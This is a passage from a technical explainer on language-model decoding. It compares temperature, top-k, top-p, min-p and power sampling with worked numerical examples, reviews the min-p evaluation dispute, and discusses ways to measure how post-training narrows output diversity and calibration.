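Most of the damage occurs within a narrow range of temperatures. The bad tokens together become more likely than the good one when T exceeds 20 / ln(100,000), or about 1.74, but a text of 200 tokens is probably spoiled at a much lower temperature. In the rainbow sentence, the combined probability of all candidates other than "light" and "sunlight" was 0.4% at T = 1 and 57.5% at T = 3.

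Real logits don't fall into two neat groups, and the gap varies from step to step. The example also underestimates the harm from high temperature because it treats each draw as independent. In practice, a bad token stays in the context and can make further bad tokens more probable. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) includes answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote at T = 1.3. One starts an accounting problem coherently but ends in strings like "sieve Con Palette sediment conduit France called coaching". The temperature at which output breaks down varies a good deal between models.

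Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced incoherent text even at T = 1. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens to which the model gives too much probability in total. The training loss may explain this, because it is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then appears. Models therefore learn to give every token at least a little probability. For this reason, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution. On this view, removing improbable tokens before the draw is an attempt to undo the smoothing.

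### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The three common rules all keep the most probable tokens but differ in where they set the cutoff. The examples use the soup probabilities at T = 1.

**Top-k** keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 it keeps "hot" and "salty", whose probabilities add up to 0.881. Dividing each probability by 0.881 gives 0.731 for "hot" and 0.269 for "salty".

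**Top-p**, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches p. With p = 0.9, "hot" and "salty" total only 0.881, so "cold" is also included, which brings the total to 0.968. Dividing each probability by 0.968 gives the new probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

**Min-p** keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a setting of 0.1, the minimum is a tenth of 0.644, or 0.064. "Cold" is kept at 0.087 and "thin" is removed at 0.032, so in this example min-p keeps the same tokens as top-p. Nguyen and colleagues proposed the rule in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommend settings between 0.05 and 0.1.

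The rules keep different numbers of candidates when the distribution is very peaked or very flat. Suppose five candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 3 keeps three, and so does top-p with p = 0.95, because the first two add up to only 0.94. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first. If there are instead twenty candidates with a probability of 0.05 each, top-k still keeps three, top-p keeps nineteen and min-p keeps all twenty. A fixed k is therefore hard to choose, because a small k makes text bland when many words are suitable, and a large k lets in unsuitable words when only a few are suitable.

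Top-p can also remove too many tokens. Hewitt and colleagues report that for a document starting with "Donald", it removed every next word except "Trump". This happens whenever a single token has a probability of at least p. Min-p at 0.1 would not keep any more tokens there, since another token would need about a tenth of the top token's probability to be kept.

Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. For example, if a model never overestimates a token's probability by more than 0.001, any token it assigns more than 0.001 must have a true probability above zero. The guarantee does not limit how many good tokens the rule discards.

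### Temperature before or after truncation

A program can apply temperature before or after truncating the distribution. For top-k, the order makes no difference because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. For top-p and min-p, the order can change which tokens are kept.

With T = 2 and p = 0.9, the result depends on whether temperature or top-p comes first. If temperature comes first, "hot", "salty" and "cold" have a combined probability of only 0.898, so top-p also keeps "thin", which has a probability of 0.102. If top-p comes first, it removes "thin" at T = 1, and the later flattening can't restore it. "Hot", "salty" and "cold" then have probabilities of 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186.

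A min-p setting of 0.1 keeps every token whose logit is within ln 10, or 2.30, of the highest. If the sampler applies temperature before min-p, this limit becomes 2.30 × T. The logit for "thin" is 3 below that for "hot", so min-p keeps "thin" only when T exceeds 1.3. At T = 0.5 the limit is 1.15, and min-p removes "cold" too.

The same arithmetic shows how well each rule keeps out bad tokens in the large vocabulary when temperature is applied first. At T = 1.5, the good token has a probability of 0.861. Top-p with p = 0.9 must add 0.039 from bad tokens with probabilities of about 0.0000014 each, so it admits about 28,000 of them, and each draw has a 4.4% chance of picking one. Top-k with k = 40 admits 39 bad tokens, and the probability that 200 draws include none of them is about 99% at T = 1.5 and 70% at T = 2. Min-p at 0.1 admits no bad tokens until T reaches 8.7.

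Widely used programs apply temperature and truncation in different orders. Nguyen and colleagues describe min-p in Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM as running after temperature, while La Rosa reports that llama.cpp truncates first by default. The same temperature and truncation settings can therefore produce different text in different software. La Rosa also notes that llama.cpp's server defaults to a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, so someone who sets only the temperature may be truncating without knowing it.

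Some newer rules avoid the problem by working on the logits. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. In the soup example the standard deviation is 1.12, so n = 1 keeps "hot" and "salty". Dividing the logits by T also divides their standard deviation by T, so the rule keeps the same two words at any temperature. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) instead set the cutoff at a steep drop near the top of the sorted logits, which is also independent of T. They argue that temperature otherwise both varies the choice among plausible tokens and lets in noise.

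### Does min-p improve on the older rules?

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gave better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored as follows.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
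| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p's lead over top-p at T = 1.5 is far too large to be chance. Its three-point lead at T = 1 is borderline, because each score has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. Top-p at T = 0.7 has the best result in the table, so a user who wanted correct answers would have had no reason to choose the higher temperatures at which min-p scores higher than top-p.

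This is close to the main objection of Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They ran GSM8K on nine base models and their post-trained versions at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p, and compared the best score each sampling rule could reach after trying the same number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. Min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models in a rerun with a different prompt format.

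Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalysed the original human ratings, in which 54 people scored short stories for quality and diversity. The first version of the min-p paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. It had also pooled all the conditions, including one where top-p ran at p = 0.1, a very restrictive setting. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve comparisons in the high-diversity condition. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

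That result refutes the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that the rules are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, and the correction is strict. But the same people rated all the stories, so the twelve results aren't independent. Nguyen and colleagues say their second human study reinforced their findings. The critics reply that min-p led in that study only in conditions where every method scored below its best. The second study also applied temperature before truncation, unlike the first, so it tested a different procedure.

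Much of the disagreement comes from how each group treats temperature when comparing methods. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at a given temperature because users often pick a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each method at its best temperature, and they accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures. The evidence supports min-p as protection for someone who needs a high temperature and applies that temperature before truncation, as the arithmetic above predicts. It gives little reason to expect better text at ordinary temperatures, and La Rosa's later tests, on tasks with checkable answers, support the same conclusion.

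Small differences at ordinary temperatures are hard to measure. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) starts from the fact that when two rules each keep the most likely tokens down to some cutoff, one rule's set always contains the other's. In the soup example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 differ only in whether they keep "cold". A program can run both rules on shared random numbers so that they write the same text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them allows. In this example, that happens 9% of the time.

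With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, outputs from min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of runs. Across eight pairs of settings, however, the differences in accuracy were tiny. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that detecting a one-point difference takes at least 14,686 problems, with one answer per problem and both sampling rules tested on the same problems. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, which would be enough if both rules used the same random numbers and generated eight answers per problem. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and they estimate that it would need about 210 answers to each.

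## Why sharpening each token differs from sharpening the whole answer

A low temperature raises the probability of the most likely token at every step, but it may not raise the probability of the most likely answer, as an example with two tokens shows.

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three continuations are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. By the chain rule, each of the three answers starting with A has a probability of 0.2, and the one starting with B has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more probable first token, so it produces an answer half as probable as the one starting with B.

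Sampling at T = 0.5 has the same weakness. The program squares 0.6 and 0.4 and divides each square by their sum, which gives A a probability of 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69. The probability of each answer through A rises to 0.23, while the probability of the answer through B, which is the model's most probable answer, drops from 0.4 to 0.31.

If we square the probabilities of the four whole answers instead, we get 0.04 three times and 0.16 once, which sum to 0.28. The answer through B then has a probability of 0.57, and the three answers through A have a total of 0.43. Researchers call this a power distribution. It raises the probability of every whole answer to an exponent α and divides by the sum of the results. The matching temperature for single tokens is 1/α, and the gap between the two methods widens as α grows.

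| Exponent α | Temperature | Probability of A, sharpening each token | Probability of A, sharpening whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| towards infinity | towards 0 | 1 | 0 |

### What temperature leaves out

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the idea that the two methods are equivalent as a common misconception. Temperature sampling adds the probabilities of all the answers that go through A and then squares the total, which gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36. The power distribution squares each probability before adding, which gives 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12.

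Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as a single factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token a in context s is

$$p_\alpha(a \mid s) \;\propto\; p(a \mid s)^\alpha \sum_y p(y \mid s, a)^\alpha$$

where y runs over all the ways the answer could continue. The part before the sum is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The sum is 1 if the continuation is certain and smaller if the probability is spread over many continuations. For A it is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and for B it is 1. Multiplying 0.36 by 1/3 and 0.16 by 1 gives 0.12 and 0.16, the same totals as before.

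Per-token temperature loses this factor because it renormalises at every step. After A, the program scales the three squared probabilities back up so that they add to 1, which removes the information that the token after A was uncertain. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the procedure "myopic". The sampling rule uses only the next token's probabilities at each step, even when the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate, as they are here.

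The rule that entropy rises with temperature therefore holds for one step but not always for a whole answer. In the A/B example, the entropy over the four answers peaks at 1.39 when T is about 0.37, where all four are equally likely, then drops to 1.33 at T = 1 and 1.29 at T = 2. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows the same reversal in another toy model. Someone who lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers could therefore get more varied ones, though toy models don't show how often that happens in practice.

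### Ways to approximate whole-answer sharpening

An exact calculation would need the probability of every possible answer, so programs approximate.

**Beam search** with two partial texts keeps and extends both A and B, so it finds the answer that has probability 0.4. Keeping k texts takes about k times the computation and cache memory. Beam search looks for one highly probable answer rather than sampling from the power distribution. It can also discard a good opening. If three openings had probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, a beam of two would drop the third even if its continuation were certain. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* describes beam search as only a partial remedy for choosing tokens without lookahead.

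**Markov chain methods** start with a complete draft and repeatedly rewrite it. The program picks a position, generates new text from there, and compares the new version with the old one to decide which to keep. The usual procedure, called Metropolis–Hastings, always accepts some rewrites and accepts others only with a certain probability. Suppose α = 2 and the program always rewrites from the first token at temperature 1. The chance of accepting a rewrite is then the new answer's probability divided by the old one's, capped at 1. From an answer through A, the program proposes B 40% of the time and always accepts it. From B, it proposes A 60% of the time and accepts half of those proposals, so it moves 30% of the time. In the long run it spends 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 57% of its time at B, which matches B's probability under the power distribution.

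The method can need a great many rewrites when answers have hundreds of tokens, and each rewrite has to wait for the decision on the previous one. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute part of this slowness to choosing the starting positions uniformly at random, since most tokens are nearly certain and rewriting from them changes little. Their version starts more of its rewrites where the model's entropy is high.

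**Resampling** generates many candidates at once, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) samples each candidate at temperature 1/α and restores the missing factor as a weight. Of 1,300 candidates at T = 0.5, about 900 would start with A and 400 with B. Each A candidate gets a weight of 1/3 and each B candidate a weight of 1. The totals are 300 and 400, so A's share is again 0.43. On mathematics problems with the model Qwen2.5-7B, this took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28.3 times for the Markov chain. It is faster because the candidates run in parallel, but the hardware still has to compute all of them.

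Ji and colleagues estimate the factor directly by writing several trial continuations for each leading candidate token. According to Azizi and colleagues, this takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) instead trains a model to imitate the sharpened distribution, which moves the extra computation from answering to training.

### Does it improve answers?

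Karan and Du used a Markov chain with α = 4. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25, attempts ten rewrites from random positions in the text so far, then starts the next block. They compared it with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
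|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on both Qwen models without any training. Lowering the temperature produced 63% to 77% of power sampling's improvement with no extra computation. The remaining three to eight points required generating 8.84 times as many tokens, for answers averaging 679 tokens. This multiple grows with answer length because each rewrite replaces, on average, half of the text so far. By the same formula, it would be 40 for a 3,072-token answer.

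On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the GRPO training used mathematics and had lowered Phi's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Karan and Du also report that power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.9% to 62.2%, but Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for the same model with ordinary sampling, so much of the apparent gain may depend on how the test was set up.

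In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the Markov chain on three other models and found gains of only 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500. Their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, which left less to gain. They found no consistent improvement on the harder AIME problems. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

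Reinforcement learning raised accuracy for one of these models on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of that gain by using the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of positions. Making the untrained model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. A single token can evidently change the chance that the rest of the answer is correct, but sharpening the untrained model's distribution did not select the tokens that would improve it.

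Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the samplers reach the power distribution. In their resampling test with 64 candidates, within 64 tokens the weights became so uneven that only about eight candidates effectively counted. They also tried a cruder method that, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable of 16 partial texts. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. The mathematics gains seem to come from selecting probable texts, whether or not the selection follows the power distribution. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cruder method did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models.

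Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution itself by training models towards it. They used the penalised reinforcement learning objective with the answer's log-probability as the reward, scaled so that the optimum is the power distribution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500, three points above low-temperature sampling, and Phi gained about two points. The Qwen base model collapsed into far too short answers.

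### Why the most probable answer is often not the best

That collapse happens because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, which favors short answers regardless of quality. If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation is more probable than that if the model gives the end token a probability of just 0.001 at the start.

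Machine translation had this problem too. Translation systems relied on beam search, and in the late 2010s researchers found that widening the beam beyond a modest size often made translations worse. When they searched exhaustively, they found that the most probable translation of many sentences was an empty one. Narrow beams had worked partly because they missed the most probable translations. Talwar and colleagues think that today's power samplers similarly avoid the collapse because they don't converge.

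One common remedy is to rank answers by average log-probability per token. When Talwar and colleagues used this average to choose among several answers from the Qwen base model, accuracy on MATH500 was 67.2%, compared with 62.6% when they used total log-probability. Averaging doesn't prevent repetition, though, because the text in a loop like GPT-2's is highly probable.

The most probable text can also be wrong when the right answer has many wordings. Suppose the three continuations of A are different derivations of the same correct result, and B leads to a wrong one. Ordinary sampling gives the correct result with probability 0.6. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers cuts this to 0.43, and α = 4 cuts it to 0.16. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours the wrong result here, although it favoured the best answer in the earlier example with the same probabilities.

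Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect when a program generates several solutions and takes a majority vote on their final answers. Switching to power sampling with α = 4 lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. In a setting they examined closely, the total probability of correct solutions tended to rise, but the probability of the most likely wrong answer rose more.

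Yang and colleagues also point out that the same exponent affects some problems far more than others. With α = 4, the ratio between two solutions' probabilities grows about 20 times if their log-probabilities differ by 1, and about ten trillion times if they differ by 10. They therefore weight solutions by their rank within each problem and limit the advantage of the top ones. Strong whole-answer sharpening is a poor default for an operator who plans to take a vote.

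### What next-token probabilities can represent

None of this means that a model writing one token at a time is unable to represent a distribution over whole answers. Blondel and colleagues start with an energy-based model, which gives each complete answer a score and makes its probability proportional to e to the power of that score. They show that one can convert any such model into next-token logits with exactly the same distribution over answers:

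$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s,a), \qquad V(s,a) = \log \sum_b e^{q(sa,\,b)}$$

Here q is the logit of token a in context s, r is the token's own contribution to the score, and b runs over the tokens that could follow. V, the term for the future, is zero for the end token. The calculation works backwards from the ends of all possible answers.

For the squared A/B distribution, r is twice the logarithm of each token's probability, or −1.02 for A and −1.83 for B. The future term is ln(1/3) = −1.10 for A and 0 for B. The logits are therefore −2.12 and −1.83, and the softmax gives A a probability of 0.43. Without the future term, A's probability would be 0.69, the same as with per-token temperature. The future term depends on the exponent, so dividing a model's logits by T doesn't give the right logits for the sharpened distribution over whole answers, even if the model's logits are perfect at T = 1.

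This equivalence shows that a model can take the future into account even though it outputs one token at a time. It doesn't show that trained models calculate V accurately. Blondel and colleagues prove that small errors in the logits cause a bounded error in the distribution over answers, but the bound grows with answer length. They also show that a large enough transformer, the type of network behind chat models, can approximate the logits as closely as desired. That construction needs vectors whose size grows with the vocabulary, whereas gpt-oss-120b uses vectors of 2,880 numbers with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

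Even an accurate V would not show that a model had planned a particular later word, because V is a single number for each candidate token that combines all of that token's possible continuations.

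## How to measure whether post-training has narrowed the distribution

A base model sampled at temperature 1 roughly reproduces the variety of human text. Post-training moves a chat model away from that distribution, so its samples at temperature 1 show how much variety remains, which may be far less than in human text.

Human raters may add to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers whose correctness people had rated equal, and found that helpfulness ratings tended to favour the answer that a base model considered more probable. Suppose the reward is the answer's true value plus α times the logarithm of its reference probability. The best distribution under the KL penalty is then

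$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, only the first factor varies, so training sharpens the distribution over whole answers, as a power distribution does. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and four equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 end up with probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of what Zhang and colleagues call bias may be a preference for better writing.

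### Entropy per token

Entropy per token is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over every position in replies the model writes at temperature 1. Comparing the base and chat versions requires using the same prompts for both. The calculation requires the full distribution, which providers of closed models rarely supply.

Average entropy per token doesn't distinguish variation in wording from variation in content. Suppose a model opens a 500-token reply with "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely", each equally likely, and then always tells the same story. Its entropy per token is ln 3 / 500, or 0.0022 nats. Another model uses its first word to choose between two completely different 500-token stories, each equally likely and always written the same way. Its entropy per token is lower, at ln 2 / 500, or 0.0014 nats, although its replies vary more in content.

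The measure is more useful for following one model through training. Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that entropy dropped steeply early in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and that accuracy levelled off as entropy neared zero. *PRISM* (2026) explains that accuracy stalls because a model learns little from the rewards once its attempts are all variants of one solution. In GRPO, for example, eight identical answers all receive the average score, so the rewards don't change the model. But entropy doesn't have to fall at every position. In the earlier multiplication example, reward training at β = 0.5 raises the entropy of the first token from 0.61 to 0.69.

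### Distinct answers over repeated samples

A more direct method is to ask the same question many times in separate chats and count the answers that differ in substance. Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, with 100 open-ended questions and 15 answers to each. They used a small classifier to decide whether an answer was equivalent to an earlier one. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 at a temperature of 0.6.

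Another method is to convert each answer to a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and measure the average distance between the vectors. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used this method on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

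| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by only two other models, which probably explains its steep first drop. Instruct started from the Think model as it was after its first stage and trained on a broader mix of answers, so its −38 is a partial recovery from that drop. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1, so the figures may understate the gap at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Its variety score for poems fell from 45.4% before post-training to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8%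 after DPO.

The result depends heavily on which kind of variety is measured. In the Think model's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling similar stories in different words. Small samples can also miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 14% of sets of 15 samples.

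The prompt format can also distort a comparison. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat models use to separate turns make answers more alike. A tester who uses these markers only with the chat version therefore measures the combined effect of format and training.

### Agreement with a known target

For prompts where the right frequencies are known, a tester can check whether each answer appears as often as it should, which a count of distinct answers doesn't show. If the tester asks for one roll of a fair die in each of 600 separate chats, every face should come up about 100 times. If "4" comes up 300 times and every other face 60 times, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and expected shares, is 0.33. This means that a third of the rolls would have to change for all faces to be equally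 common. Chance typically moves a face's share by only about 1.5 percentage points in 600 rolls.

The rolls have to come from separate chats. Within a single chat, a model could write the numbers 1 to 6 in order a hundred times and match the target perfectly without any randomness.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey, sampling each question 500 times. They tried to make a small chat model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. When told which group to imitate, the model gave less varied answers than real people did. Versions fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts better matched people's answers to individual questions, but often overstated how much people in a group disagree.

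A model can match the distribution of people's answers to every question and still miss how their answers to different questions are related. Williams and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups, then compared the models' correlations with the human ones. The agreement was 0.09 for the fine-tuned versions and 0.16 for the prompted ones. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 on the same measure.

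### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. The probability can come from the softmax or from a number the model writes in its reply, and the two may differ.

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% on another 40, of which 26 are right. The actual rates are 75% and 65%, so the gaps are 15 and 5 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, which here is 11 points.

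OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training weakened the match. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected a similar mismatch in one of their models. Both results are weak evidence about current chat models because they come from older ones.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated with no variety in its answers. If it always answers "California" with 100% confidence when asked to name a US state, it is always right. A well-calibrated model may also be no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero.

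### Why a higher temperature does not undo narrowing

Narrowing lowers entropy and a higher sampling temperature raises it, so raising the temperature seems like the obvious remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested this on base models whose training text is public, so their results concern a shortfall in diversity that exists before any post-training.

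They took up to 30,000 short openings from the training text, usually three tokens long, and compared the two tokens that followed in the text with two tokens generated by the model. Most openings have only one human continuation, so nobody can calculate the entropy for each opening separately. Wu and Farnia instead pooled all the pairs and built two tables of similarities. One, K_X, compares every opening with every other. The other, K_XY, multiplies those similarities by the similarities between the continuations. For n pairs, their measure is

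$$H(Y \mid X) = S\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_{XY}\right) - S\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\right), \qquad S(A) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

where the λ are the eigenvalues of a table. S is 0 if all the entries describe identical items and ln n if the items have nothing in common. Subtracting the second term removes the variety that comes from the openings themselves. The exponential of the result is an effective number of distinguishable continuations, shown here for 20,000 pairs.

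| Source of the continuations | OLMo-1B | Pythia-1B | GPT-Neo-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

At temperature 1 the models fall 8% to 12% short, and the newer OLMo-3-7B also falls 12% short. A count of country names supports the ranking. The names in OLMo's training continuations were as varied as 54 equally common names, compared with 42 at temperature 1 and 27 under greedy decoding.

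Some of the gap may come from the experiment's design. Many openings are the first words of a paragraph from the middle of a document, and the model isn't given the text that came before. With 64-token continuations, OLMo's gap at temperature 1 shrinks from 6% to 4% when the opening grows from 8 tokens to 32. Wu and Farnia attribute this to longer openings leaving fewer plausible continuations, and both explanations may be true.

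They then raised OLMo's temperature to about 1.9, where its entropy matched that of the training text. The distributions still differed. About 7% of the model's output fell outside the region that the training continuations occupy. The output was also less probable than the real text under a separate language model, with an average negative log-probability of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

Entropy can recover without probability returning to the suitable words that lost it. For example, suppose four words would suit a sentence equally well, but a narrowed model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.009, and spreads the remaining 0.001 across a thousand unsuitable words.

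| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite word | 90% | 39% |
| The three good alternatives | 9.9% | 21% |
| The thousand unsuitable words | 0.1% | 41% |

Flattening raises the probability of every unlikely token, whether it is a good alternative or nonsense. Truncating first would remove the unsuitable words here, but it would also remove any good word that training had made as unlikely as they are. Flattening works better when the answer is a single token and there are few candidates, as in Anthropic's multiple-choice test. If training had simply squared the probabilities of one-token answers, a temperature of 2 would restore them exactly. No single temperature would reverse the same change to longer answers, because temperature acts on the distribution for each token, not on the distribution over whole answers.

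Wu and Farnia propose generating ten continuations for each opening and giving more weight to the neglected ones. This kept 97.9% of the output within the training text's region, compared with 93% at the higher temperature. But its average negative log-probability was 3.71, much further from the real text's 4.68 than the higher-temperature output was. Wu and Farnia count the lower number as better, but when the goal is to match a distribution, being too low is also an error. The method also can't recover a continuation that the model never generated.

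### Asking for several answers, or for reasoning in another language

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to prompt the model for five answers, each with a probability. The prompt can also limit the answers to those with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a model prompted for one joke produces the most typical one, but prompting it for a distribution produces something closer to what the base model learned. In Tulu 3 after DPO, the method raised the variety score for poems from 10.8% to about 30%, which is two-thirds of the base model's score.

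Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once, since the earlier answers are then in the context and the model can avoid repeating them. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Separate requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for the probability of each answer, scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities seemed to matter more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

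*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later tested prompts on simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all possible answers had covered 92.8% of the valid ones, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Part of the difference comes from where the instruction was placed. When both requests were in the system prompt, also asking for probabilities improved coverage slightly with GPT-4o and by six points with Llama. The plain request is a sensible first choice for listing facts, but this test doesn't settle which prompt is better for creative writing.

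Xu and Zhang changed the language in which a model reasons while keeping its answers in English. They started the reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language. Qwen3-8B gave 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English, compared with an average of 5.4 across 14 other languages, 6.2 in Hebrew, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language for each answer. Another model rated the answers' quality, and the average fell by only one point out of 100. The gains were smaller on a second set of questions, where Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from reasoning in a single non-English language.

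They also compared several remedies on questions from the World Values Survey, scoring the spread of the answers from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English reasoning, T = 0.6 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| English reasoning, T = 1 | 39.0 | 43.6 |
| Asking for novel answers | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 59.0 | 50.4 |

Changing the prompt or the language increased the spread of answers far more than raising the temperature to 1, but the best method depended on the model. The scores reward any increase in spread, so a model that picked survey answers completely at random would score highest. The table therefore doesn't show which method comes closest to what people believe.

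### When narrowing is desirable

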